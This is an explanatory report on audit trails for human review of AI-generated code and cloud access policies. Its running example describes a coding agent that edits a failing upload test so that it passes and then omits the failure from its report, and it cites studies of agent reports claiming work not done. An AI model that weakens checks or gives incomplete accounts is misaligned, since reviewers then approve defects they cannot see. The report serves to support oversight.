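# Documentation and audit trails for human review of AI-generated code and configurations

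## What is an audit trail for AI-generated code, and why would a reviewer need one?

An audit trail for AI-generated code is a set of linked records from which someone can later reconstruct who requested a software change, what the AI system did, which checks ran and who approved the result. Software teams kept such records long before AI wrote code, because many people work on the same program and the team needs to know who changed what. Much of the code now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a code repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history), edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, contrasts agents with earlier coding assistants, which suggested lines, completed functions or pointed out errors while a developer did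 the rest.

Agents also write configuration files and security policies. Configuration files set how software or infrastructure behaves but are not program code. Security policies are files of machine-enforced rules about who or what may take which actions on which resources. People usually approve both through the same process as code.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online storage service logs users out after 30 minutes without activity, and its security team wants 15. A developer gives the request to a coding agent. The agent searches the repository, finds the timeout in a configuration file and changes it to 15. It then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as intended. One test, which simulates a customer uploading a large file for 20 minutes without touching the keyboard, fails because the session now ends before the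 upload finishes. The agent opens the test file, shortens the simulated upload to 10 minutes and runs the tests again, and they all pass.

The agent saves its work as a commit, one saved change in the project's version-control history. The version-control system identifies each commit by a hash, a string of characters computed from the commit's contents, so any later alteration produces a different hash. Anyone can use the commit to generate a diff, a list of the lines the change adds, removes or alters. The only changes here are from 30 to 15 in one file and from 20 to 10 in another. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it joins the main code. The agent also writes the request's description, reporting that it reduced the session timeout and updated the affected test, and that all tests pass.

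Opening the pull request starts automated checks. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists typical ones, such as searching for leftover "to-do" notes, checking formatting, and testing whether the new code breaks existing functions. A colleague then reads the diff, asks questions or requests changes, and approves. The merge adds the commit to the main code. GitHub runs the largest platform for hosting code, and its *Code review in the age of AI* dates this process to 2008, when the company put the diff, comments, approvals and a merge button on one page. The button stayed inactive until another developer approved. Most coding agents still submit their work through the same process.

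Every statement in the agent's description is true, but the service now cuts off long uploads, and no test will reveal it because the agent weakened the one test that would have. This is a silent defect, an error that existing tests and checks do not reveal. A reviewer could still catch this one because the diff shows the changed number in the test file, but the diff does not show that the agent changed it because the test had failed a minute earlier.

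### What human review is for

Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, trace code review back to the formal, in-person code inspections of the 1970s. Pair programming, in which two developers write code together, followed in the 1990s and 2000s. As teams spread across the world, the discussion moved into written comments that people exchange at different times. In their survey, 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, reported spending a median of about three hours a week on review. They mostly review production code, but also tests, documentation and configuration files.

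The obvious purpose of review is to find defects. The reviewer of the timeout change reads two altered lines and tries to think of what they might break. The reviewer also compares the change with what somebody wanted, because a change can work exactly as written and still be the wrong one. No test can settle whether the security team meant to log out a customer in the middle of an upload, because a test only compares the software with an expectation that someone has already written down. Review also spreads knowledge within a team, so that at least two people have some idea of how the timeout works.

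The remaining purpose is responsibility. Dorner and colleagues describe review as a way of distributing and reinforcing responsibility within a team, and point out that tools cannot bear responsibility. GitHub assigns it to the developer who merges the code, whether or not a model wrote it. That is a workable rule for deciding whom to call when something breaks, but it does not by itself give that developer a way to know what they are taking responsibility for.

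### What changes when no person wrote the code

When a person writes the code, a reviewer can draw on more than the diff. The reviewer may know that the author has maintained the login code for years or tends to rush on Fridays. They can also ask why a test changed and get an answer from the person who changed it and is responsible for the result. According to Dorner and colleagues, trust in code review has traditionally rested on interpersonal knowledge, shared context and identifiable contributors.

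An agent's track record and explanations are less useful to a reviewer than a human author's. The track record is hard to use because the same product may run on a different model from one month to the next. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions, which contained 15 distinct model versions. A reviewer who asks an agent why it made a change will get a fluent reply, but that reply is newly generated text, and earlier research cited in the paper found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. The developer who typed the request knows why the team wanted a shorter timeout, but if they stepped away while the agent worked, they may not know why it changed the upload test.

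The argument that reviewers should judge the code and not its author has some merit, because the diff alone is enough to catch many defects. Maintainers of open-source projects have always reviewed changes from strangers, and in GitHub's interviews developers questioned model-generated diffs as hard as those of their colleagues (GitHub sells a coding agent and gives no numbers for this finding). But the diff is not enough for the timeout change, where the edit to the test looks like routine upkeep until the reviewer learns the order in which things happened. A human author could have explained that order when asked, but for an agent's change it has to come from a record.

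### Records the agent composes and records made by something else

In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's scheme, a working agent leaves three records. The stated plan is what the agent announces it will do, in prose or as a task list. The execution log lists, in order, each file the agent read or edited and each command it ran. The self-report is the agent's account of what it did, such as a closing message or a pull request description.

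The agent composes the plan and the self-report, while the software around it records the execution log, adding an entry each time an action runs. Much of the later sections depends on this difference between composed and recorded accounts. A composed account can be accurate, as the one in the timeout example is, but a reader can check it only against something the agent did not write.

| Record | How it comes about | In the timeout example |
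|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent composes it | Find the timeout, change it, run the tests |
| Self-report | The agent composes it | Timeout reduced, affected test updated, all tests pass |
| Execution log | The software running the agent records it | Search, edit, failed test run, edit to the test, passing test run |
| Diff | The version-control system computes it | 30 becomes 15; 20 becomes 10 |
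| Validation evidence | Test or analysis software produces it | A passing test run on the final commit |
| Approval record | The review platform stores it, with any reasons the reviewer writes | The reviewer's name, the commit hash, the reasons if there are any |

Validation evidence is a result that others can check without relying on the agent's claims, such as a test run or a computed comparison of two security policies. An approval record shows who approved a change, which exact version they approved, and why.

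Some records mix material the agent composed with material the surrounding software recorded. A session transcript is the full exchange between user and agent, including the user's requests, the agent's replies and its tool calls (requests to the surrounding software to read a file or run a command). A provenance record shows which model produced a piece of code, which request led to it and which edits humans made. A disclosure label is a visible statement that AI wrote or helped write a change. The model name, which is part of the provenance, is composed if the agent types it into the commit message and recorded if the surrounding software adds it automatically.

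Recorded evidence also has weaknesses. The passing test run in the example is a genuine result from software that the agent does not control, but the agent had just rewritten the test. Logs can have gaps, and a person with the right access can edit them. Composed accounts leave things out because they are summaries. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. That low figure is not a fault in itself, since a closing message that mentioned every file the agent had opened would be useless, but it is a problem if the summary omits the failed test.

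### Deciding before the merge, reconstructing afterwards

Reviewers and investigators use an audit trail differently. A reviewer has to decide, often within minutes, whether to merge a change into the main code. They need a selection from the trail: the original request, the diff, the check results, and anything odd that happened. The full log is usually too long for this. The logged sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection average about 65 tool calls each, and most of those calls are irrelevant to the merge decision.

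An investigator may also need the audit trail long after the merge. If customers of the storage service complain four months later that large uploads fail, someone has to find out when the failures began and why. That person may have days to investigate but cannot recover information that nobody kept. They need to trace the faulty behaviour to the commit, then to the session in which the agent made it, and from there to the failed test, the original request and the approval. An entry that every reviewer would have skipped may explain the failure.

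The pull request is only part of the audit trail for the timeout change, though GitHub calls it the audit log. It contains the diff, the agent's description, the automated check results and the approval. The failed test run happened earlier, in the agent's session, and the pull request contains no record of it unless someone attaches the session log.

The two uses also require different evidence. A log that doesn't help reviewers spot errors could still be indispensable to an investigator, so an experiment on reviewers cannot show whether the log is worth keeping.

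### How much code, and how much review

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document with which the maker of the Claude models registered for a stock-market listing on October 26, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches users without human edits. Volume is also a poor guide to useful output. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that when the multiple was eight, earlier in the year, Anthropic thought it almost certainly overstated the gain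 in productivity. By then, the company judged Claude's code to be roughly as good as its human engineers' code.

An AI company is an extreme case. Google put its share of AI-generated code at 75% in spring 2026, and Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of 20% to 30%, though Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by* that companies count different things. On GitHub as a whole, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, teams merged 90% of the agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those without detected agent involvement. In February, the agents' rate had been lower. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of the 239 respondents reported having more pull requests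 to review since AI-authored ones became common.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how such growth affects review. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. Not all of the doubling is due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and removed company-wide trends, they found an increase by a factor of about 1.5.

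Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share examined by an automated AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, though people still commented on more pull requests than before because the total had tripled. Reviewers gave AI-authored changes at least as much scrutiny as others. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

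Thinner review did not lead to a higher share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. A rise would suggest that more bad code was getting through. As a share of all pull requests, reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise among individual developers who took up AI. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests per developer increased by a factor of 1.8. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since developers would have had to undo a large amount of plainly broken code.

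Reverts are weaker evidence about silent defects, because someone must notice the error, trace it to a particular change and choose to undo that change instead of repairing it. The shortened upload test would not show up in the figures until customers complained, and perhaps not then. He and his colleagues note that their measures miss defects, incidents and the long-term upkeep of the code. In their data, about half of all pull requests throughout the period went through on a human approval without a comment. For those changes, an investigator can find out who approved, but not what the reviewer looked at or why they thought the change was sound.

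## Which records should accompany an AI-generated code change?

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries to find out what convinces reviewers to approve a change, and whether it depends on who wrote the code. Each respondent answered matched questions about human pull requests and AI pull requests, meaning ones that an AI system mostly generated. The pairing allows comparisons within each person, so the results don't depend on some reviewers being stricter than others. The researchers recruited respondents from projects where coding agents already submit changes, from established open-source projects and through LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests.

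### What reviewers say would convince them

Respondents are more suspicious of AI pull requests than of human ones. Before looking closely, 52.7% would have high or very high trust in the code of a human pull request, compared with 15.5% for an AI one. When each respondent's two ratings are compared, 64.9% rated the AI pull request lower, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated the AI one higher. This suspicion also affects what they accept as grounds for approval and what they want to receive with the change.

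| Share of respondents who | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval while a doubt remains that they cannot resolve in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve anyway and write the doubt down | 19.8% | 5.5% |
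| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Want a summary of generated and manually edited parts | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Want an explicit ownership statement | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Although respondents relied less on tests for AI changes, they reported running or inspecting them more often (65.0%, against 52.1% for human changes). Both answers would make sense if reviewers found tests useful for investigating a change but a poor reason to approve it. A reviewer would see tests this way if they suspected that the agent had written the test to suit the code, as it did with the upload test in the timeout example.

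Respondents also chose a statement of intent less often for AI pull requests, but it was still the most popular choice. The question asked for the two most useful items, so some respondents may have chosen an ownership statement over a statement of intent without valuing intent any less. About half the respondents gave the same main ground for approving human and AI changes, and missing or weak tests would stop a review almost equally often for human changes (47.7%) and AI changes (46.9%).

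All these figures are stated preferences. Nobody reviewed any code for the survey, so it cannot show whether an ownership statement helps reviewers find more defects or finish sooner. Reviewers may want a record that makes them more confident but no more accurate. Asking respondents to compare human and AI changes may also have encouraged them to report a difference, although they could always report none. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies that measure defect detection, confidence and review time.

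### Eight candidate records

If reviewers approve AI changes mostly based on their own reasoning, the best record to attach is one that helps them find the critical cases quickly. Some records do this much better than others.

| Record | Who produces it | Question it helps answer | What it cannot establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and constraints | The person who wants the change | Is this the change somebody wanted? | That the code does it, or that the request was complete | A few lines; may include customer details or unreleased plans |
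| Model and tool version | The agent's software, or the submitter from memory | Which system wrote this? | Whether the code is correct | One line |
| Plan | The agent, sometimes with human revisions | What approach and scope did the work start with? | That the agent kept to it | Up to a few pages; goes out of date as the work proceeds |
| Session transcript | The software running the agent | What happened, and in what order? | Whether the result is right | Often thousands of entries; may contain passwords and private data |
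| List of generated and human-edited parts | Editing software, or the submitter from memory | Which parts did no person write? | That anyone understood or checked a part | Short as a summary, long if it goes line by line |
| Assumptions and open doubts | The agent or submitter, with the submitter confirming | What should I check first? | Assumptions that nobody noticed | A few lines; may delay approval |
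| Validation evidence | Test, measurement and analysis software | Does the change behave as the submitter claims? | Behaviour that no check covers | A short summary, but long raw output that can contain secrets |
| Ownership statement | The human submitter | Who can explain this and repair it later? | That the person really understands the change | One sentence, easy to sign without reading the code |

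### The request and the loss of intent

The request is the easiest record to attach and probably the most harmful to leave out. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of what happens without it. The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then randomly sampled 3,100 of those from 2025 and 2026 that dealt with code review. They used language models to attach short labels to passages, each with a verbatim quotation, and then developed a theory by hand of how 26 factors influence one another.

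One of these factors is what they call code opacity, meaning that the design rationale is missing because no human author formed the intent behind the code. Practitioners describe three effects on review. It takes longer because reviewers must reconstruct the intent before checking the code against it. Reviewers also catch fewer problems, even when they make a full effort, because they need the intent to judge whether the code is correct. Finally, people become less willing to review, and one practitioner called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

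Some writers of the 3,100 opinion documents sell review tools, and others may have used a language model to write the text. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims for others to test. The claim about lost intent is plausible but has not been measured.

The intent behind an AI-generated change may not be entirely lost, because somebody did ask for the change. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes how that intent develops. A developer begins with an incomplete request, sees that the agent has misunderstood its limits, adds constraints, rejects a design and eventually accepts a version that works. The diff preserves only that version. The first prompt (the text the developer typed to the agent) is a poor record of the request because it lacks everything the developer added later. A reviewer needs the request as it stood at the end, with its constraints.

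Some people would go further and have reviewers examine the prompt too. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents that took a position on the future of the pull request, and found such proposals in six. Four would give reviewers the prompt as an additional input, while the other two would have outside contributors submit a prompt instead of code. Accepting prompts instead of code saves maintainers from reading a stranger's patch, but practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample complain that an agent's output differs from run to run, so someone still has to review the code that a prompt produces.

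### Where the code came from

The model and tool version is little help to a reviewer looking at a single change, but it is useful to an investigator who has traced a defect to one model version and wants to find everything else that version wrote. Many projects ask for it anyway, since it takes only one line. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that contribution guidelines commonly recommend naming the tool, stating how much it helped, and adding a trailer, a line in a standard format at the end of the commit message. Scientific Python's guide prescribes "Assisted-by:" followed by the agent software and the model, and allows only humans to be listed as co-authors.

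A list of generated and human-edited parts can be coarse or fine. The picoclaw project has contributors choose among three levels: fully AI-generated with human review, mostly AI-generated with significant human modifications, and mostly human-written. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) describes a finer, shared format for recording AI contributions next to human ones in a project's history. Several makers of coding tools support it. Developers studied in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) wanted to tell AI contributions from human ones, and one also wanted to see which prompts had produced which code. The developers disagreed about whether the history of the AI interaction would affect how they review.

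Such a list is most useful when a person and an agent have both worked on a change. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which reports other answers from the same 239 practitioners, uses it to decide where to focus. When an agent wrote the whole change, as is increasingly common, the list includes everything. It also doesn't show whether anyone checked the code, since a person can edit a line without understanding it or read every line carefully without editing any.

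The value of a plan depends on whether a person worked on it. In mandel_x's online discussion *If AI writes code, should the session be part of the commit?*, the developer jedberg explains that he writes a description of what he wants, has the AI turn it into a plan, and revises the plan with the AI until he is satisfied before letting it write code. He then commits the description and the plan with the code. His plan records decisions that a person made, which a plan nobody revised would not, but even a revised plan doesn't prove that the code follows it.

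### Doubts, checks and ownership

A stated assumption can help a reviewer even when it is false. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can register a hook, a function of their own that the library should call for a certain type of object. A coding agent was adding a second way of converting data, and wrote during its session that the new path would still use the registered hooks. A reviewer (in this case another AI system) tested this by registering a hook that always returned 999 and giving both paths the input "1". The old path returned 999 and the new one returned 1, so the new path had bypassed the hook. Because 1 looked like a correct conversion, a reviewer would have had less reason to suspect a problem without the agent's statement.

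An assumption has to be specific for a developer to check it. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) gives the example of an AI repairing a payment service that rejects some refunds. The AI's explanation identifies the commit that caused the fault, the test that now checks for it and one assumption for the developer to confirm: that no other part of the system ever has a legitimate reason to send a refund without a payer's identifier. A developer can confirm or refute that in minutes, whereas a list of ten general cautions would take longer to read and give them nothing to act on.

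Submitters have an incentive to leave out their doubts. If 43.9% of reviewers would block an AI-generated change over an unresolved doubt, a submitter who records one may wait longer for approval than one who doesn't. Teams that want honest entries therefore need to respond quickly to the doubts submitters record.

Validation evidence has the advantage that a reviewer can repeat the checks, provided they were run on the final version of the code. Often no such evidence exists. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real coding-agent sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code; for 186 of these, no check had run since the edit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ties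 every test verdict to the version of the code, the version of the checking software and the environment in which the check ran. These details let a reviewer verify a claim that all tests pass.

Reviewers also need to know where the tests came from. Rahman and colleagues propose that tools distinguish between tests that were only generated by an AI and tests whose expected results someone has checked independently. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked for tests that fail before the change and pass after it. A test that also passed on the old code doesn't show whether the change worked.

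Reviewers of AI-generated changes seem to want more than a named owner. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, about as many people wanted a named maintenance owner for AI changes (12.6%) as for human ones (13.8%), but twice as many wanted the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI changes as for human ones. However, a submitter can write that statement without understanding the code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask the developer to explain a central mechanism, point to the relevant lines or predict an unusual case. Nobody has tested whether this helps in everyday work, and a submitter could have the agent answer the question. Being able to explain the code now also doesn't define what the owner must do after the merge.

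### The full transcript or a short record

The main argument for attaching the whole transcript is that it contains most of the other records. *The Transcript Remembers What the Commit Message Forgot* (2026) lists information that survives nowhere else: approaches that the agent tried and abandoned, the constraint that forced an ugly workaround, and when the developer overruled the model. The order of events in the timeout example is also information of this kind. A summary can also be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that were seriously inconsistent with the code. Some understated the scope of the change, and others reported changes that the agent had not made.

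One objection to transcripts is their length. The 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S analysed contained 102,233 records, or about 2,300 per session. Even according to the article that praises transcripts, nobody reads them.

Another objection to keeping transcripts is that they can leak secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like a password or access key in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. They had high confidence in only 208 of these matches, which contained five distinct keys, but one working key can let a stranger into a system. Careful prompting does not prevent this. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a session in which an agent, while debugging, ran a command that listed the programs running on the computer. One program's entry included an access key that the user had never typed, and the key went into the transcript with the rest of the output.

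Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, although with AI systems as the reviewers. Three coding models each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 pieces of code with full transcripts. A language model compared each piece with a correct solution and wrote 882 comments in total on the problems it found. On 100 older pull requests, this procedure had recovered 81% of what human reviewers had pointed out. AI reviewers then examined the code with different records, and the researchers counted how many of the problems identified in the comments they found.

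| What the reviewer had besides the final code | Known problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full transcript | 25.9% |
| Only the messages between user and agent | 29.0% |
| A list of questions with links to the transcript | 30.4% |

The full transcript helped least of the three records. Reviewers opened only about 10% of its text, and they found slightly fewer problems with it than without it in two of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. To make the list of questions, the reviewing system read the transcript before it looked at the code and wrote down what to check, typically eight questions per change. Each important question pointed to an event in the transcript, a place in the code, a case that might break it and a check to run. In one task, the agent had repaired a failing test about which of several conflicting settings should take precedence. One question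 was whether the repair also worked when one group of settings was nested inside another, and a check along those lines exposed a bug.

The list did best on problems that explained why code had failed its task, raising the share found from 22.9% to 40.4%, though there were only 51 such problems. It was also the most expensive method, at a median of $1.13 to $2.06 per review, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the code alone and $0.45 to $0.60 for reading only the messages.

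Reviewers given only the code may have done worse partly because they did not see the task description, which every other group could read in the transcript or the material drawn from it. That cannot explain why the shorter records beat the full transcript, since both included the description. The researchers did not count false alarms, so a method could have scored well partly by raising more doubtful points. Human reviewers might also use a transcript quite differently from the language model, which left most of this material unopened even though it can read hundreds of pages in a few minutes.

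A short record of the agent's work can only be compiled if someone keeps the transcript. It makes sense to attach the short record to the code change and link to the transcript, after searching it for secrets and restricting access. Warp, a company that makes software for coding agents, recommends much the same in its documentation. Its summary covers the original prompt, the plan, the commands that changed or tested the code, the files that need extra attention, any failed commands and how the agent resolved them, and the agent's assumptions. The failed commands are the most valuable item, because a submitter who wants a quick approval is unlikely to volunteer them.

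### One change, recorded twice

The records that accompany a change should depend on what it affects. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 73.6% of respondents were likely to accept, without asking for more explanation, a low-risk AI cleanup that had passed the automated checks. For refactoring, which rewrites code and is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged, the figure was 19.7%, compared with 52.3% when a person had done it. For security-sensitive code it was 5.4%. Rahman and colleagues therefore suggest a brief note on provenance and tests for routine changes, with explicit assumptions, measurements or an expert's review added for changes that affect security, performance, stored data or the way other programs connect to the software. Security policies and configuration files need some further records.

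For the change that cut the storage service's session timeout from 30 minutes to 15, a short record could look like this (the names and numbers are invented):

- **Request:** Ticket 482 from the security team. Log users out after 15 minutes without activity; the limit is now 30.
- **AI use:** ExampleAgent 3.2 with model M-7 wrote both changed lines. No human edits.
- **Checks:** All tests pass on commit 7c1e0b4. The upload test failed at first, and the agent shortened its simulated upload from 20 minutes to 10.
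- **Open doubt:** Should a running upload count as activity?
- **Owner:** Lena Vogt. "I have read both changed lines and can explain and maintain them."

This takes less than a minute to read and would be enough for a routine change. The third entry is a reason to stop treating this change as routine, because the agent altered a test that had just failed. For the longer version, the developer has to run the original test on the new code as well as write more.

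Its layout borrows from Consensus Control, a review tool described in *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026). The tool separates claims, evidence, unresolved findings and waivers (decisions to proceed without a required check), so a missing check stays visible beside the completed ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Ticket 482 from the security team: log users out after 15 minutes without activity. The ticket does not mention uploads. |
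| Interpretation | The agent treated only keyboard and mouse input as activity. |
| Agent and model | ExampleAgent 3.2, model M-7 |
| Plan and departures | Find the timeout, change it, run the tests. The agent also edited the upload test, which was not in the plan. |
| Who wrote what | The agent wrote both changed lines. Lena Vogt edited neither. |
| Assumption to confirm | No customer needs more than 15 minutes for an upload. Nobody has checked this against usage data. |
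| Checks on commit 7c1e0b4 | All tests pass with the shortened upload. The original 20-minute upload test fails. |
| Not checked | Other long tasks that run without input, such as exporting an archive |
| Decision needed | The security team must say whether an upload keeps the session open. No waiver. |
| Transcript | Link for team members only, after a scan for passwords and keys. The failed test is entry 41. |
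| Ownership | Lena Vogt. "I have read both changed lines and the failed test. I can explain and maintain this change." |

The longer record is many times the length of the two-line change, and a team that required it for every pull request would soon get entries written without thought. For this pull request, though, the record gives the reviewer a failing test to run and the security team a question to answer before anyone merges the code.

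## What should accompany an AI-generated security policy or configuration?

A reviewer can know which model wrote a security policy and read every line of it, yet still not know who it gives access to what. *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example. The original policy lets users start and stop only the virtual machines whose owner tag carries their name. The new version removes this condition. The diff shows a few deleted lines, and nothing in the remaining lines looks wrong, but users can now shut down each other's machines.

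A policy's effect also depends on rules in other files. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace that asks to read files in a storage area called Photo, which belongs to a different customer account. AWS allows the request only if one policy gives Ace permission and another, on Photo, admits Ace's account. If a pull request adds one of these policies, a reviewer can't tell from the diff alone whether the change gives an outsider access or has no effect yet.

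Ordinary tests are little help, because developers mostly write them to check that the software can do what it should, and a service with far too much access will pass. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that automated bug-finding has a similar problem. A memory error crashes the program, so a tool can recognise it without knowing what the developer wanted. But one customer being able to read another's records is an error only if somebody has decided to forbid it, and the code seldom contains that decision.

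### Three kinds of file, and where their text comes from

Cloud access policies are the security policies for what a company stores or runs with a cloud provider. Network rules determine which machines may connect to which others. Infrastructure definitions list the servers, databases and storage that a cloud provider should create, and often include access policies and network rules. Terraform is the most widely used tool for these definitions. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites an industry ranking that put misconfiguration first among cloud risks in 2024, and analyses that attribute nearly 23% of cloud security incidents to it.

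The simplest way to generate such a file is to ask a model for it in plain language. According to research cited in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025), models that get one attempt and no feedback from tools often omit required fields or break the provider's constraints. Newer systems therefore add checks. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model turns instructions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, and critics check each draft until one is good enough.

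Software can also generate access policies from observed activity. Tenable, a security company, quotes AWS documentation on a feature that does this using an account's activity logs. This avoids vague requests, but the logs show past use, which may differ from intended use. They may include access a service never should have had, or miss a task that runs once a year. A policy generated this way still needs a statement of intent from a person, and its record should give the period the logs cover.

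### Allowed access as a set

It helps to ignore the text of a policy and look at what it allows. Each permission is a triple of who, action and resource, such as (invoice service, read file, billing folder). Let A_old be the set of triples allowed before the change, A_new the set allowed after it, and I the new access that somebody intends to grant. The reviewer then needs two things to be true:

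- **No excess access:** (A_new − A_old) − I = ∅. After removing the old access and the intended access from the new set, nothing is left.
- **No missing access:** I ⊆ A_new. The new policy allows everything that the change was supposed to allow.

A change can meet both conditions and still remove access that someone relies on. The reviewer should therefore also check A_old − A_new, which should be empty unless the request was to remove access. Real policies can also depend on circumstances such as time or network address, which add elements to each triple.

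Suppose the storage company from the timeout example has a new invoice service with no access to any files. The billing team asks a coding agent to let it read files in the billing folder, so I contains one triple. The agent writes this rule:

`allow invoice-service to Read* on *`

An asterisk is a wildcard that matches any text. The company has 40 folders, and its storage system has three actions whose names begin with "Read": reading files, reading their earlier versions, and reading the list of people they are shared with. The rule therefore allows 3 × 40 = 120 triples. Because A_old is empty, all 120 are new, and 119 are unintended: two extra actions on the billing folder and three actions on each of the other 39 folders.

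The invoice service has all the access it needs, so it works at the first attempt and nobody has a practical reason to look at the rule again. The excess also grows without any change to the policy, because the service gets three more permissions when someone creates a 41st folder.

### How a solver compares two policies

Nobody can list every triple for a real policy, because a wildcard matches an unlimited number of names. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true, removes the need to list them. Researchers have analysed access policies with solvers for two decades, according to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026). *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes the best-known industrial tool, AWS's Zelkova.

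Zelkova translates each policy into a formula about an unknown request. The formula is true if the request matches at least one rule that allows it and no rule that denies it. To compare policies X and Y, the solver looks for a request that makes X's formula true and Y's false. If no such request exists, Y allows everything that X allows. If one exists, it is an example of access that X grants and Y doesn't.

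In one example from Backes and colleagues, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, but it also lets any student read the class roster and any stranger read the answers. A person skimming Y could easily mistake the line about students for adequate protection. They report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

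The same method can check the two conditions for the invoice service. The set (A_new − A_old) − I is empty exactly when A_new lies within A_old and I combined. If somebody writes I as a small separate policy, the solver can use A_old and I combined as an upper limit on the new policy, and I alone as a lower limit. AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, uses limits of this kind, which they call ceilings and floors. It fixes them before a model writes the policy, and sends the model a counterexample whenever a draft allows too much or too little.

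AWS sells a narrower check that compares a new policy with its previous version or with a reference policy and returns a pass or a fail. In AWS's sample set-up, a failed check adds a comment to the pull request. Comparing a policy only with its previous version helps little when a change is meant to grant access, because any new access fails the check. The wildcard rule fails, but so does a correct rule for one action on one folder. The check can distinguish the two only if it uses a reference policy that includes the intended access.

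AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests automatically approving policies that conform to a reference policy and inspecting the rest more closely. That is safe only if the reference policy is strict enough. A company-wide reference policy usually sets the maximum access for everyone, so the invoice service could stay within it and still have access to 39 folders it doesn't need.

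### Where the comparison stops

The solver can't determine what anyone intended. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* says that the tool highlights statements that grant new access, and leaves users to change any they didn't intend. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes an easier approach, in which the tool first works out what the existing policies allow and the customer then identifies which of these findings are intended. Customers don't have to write a formal specification, but they do have to know what access they intend to allow.

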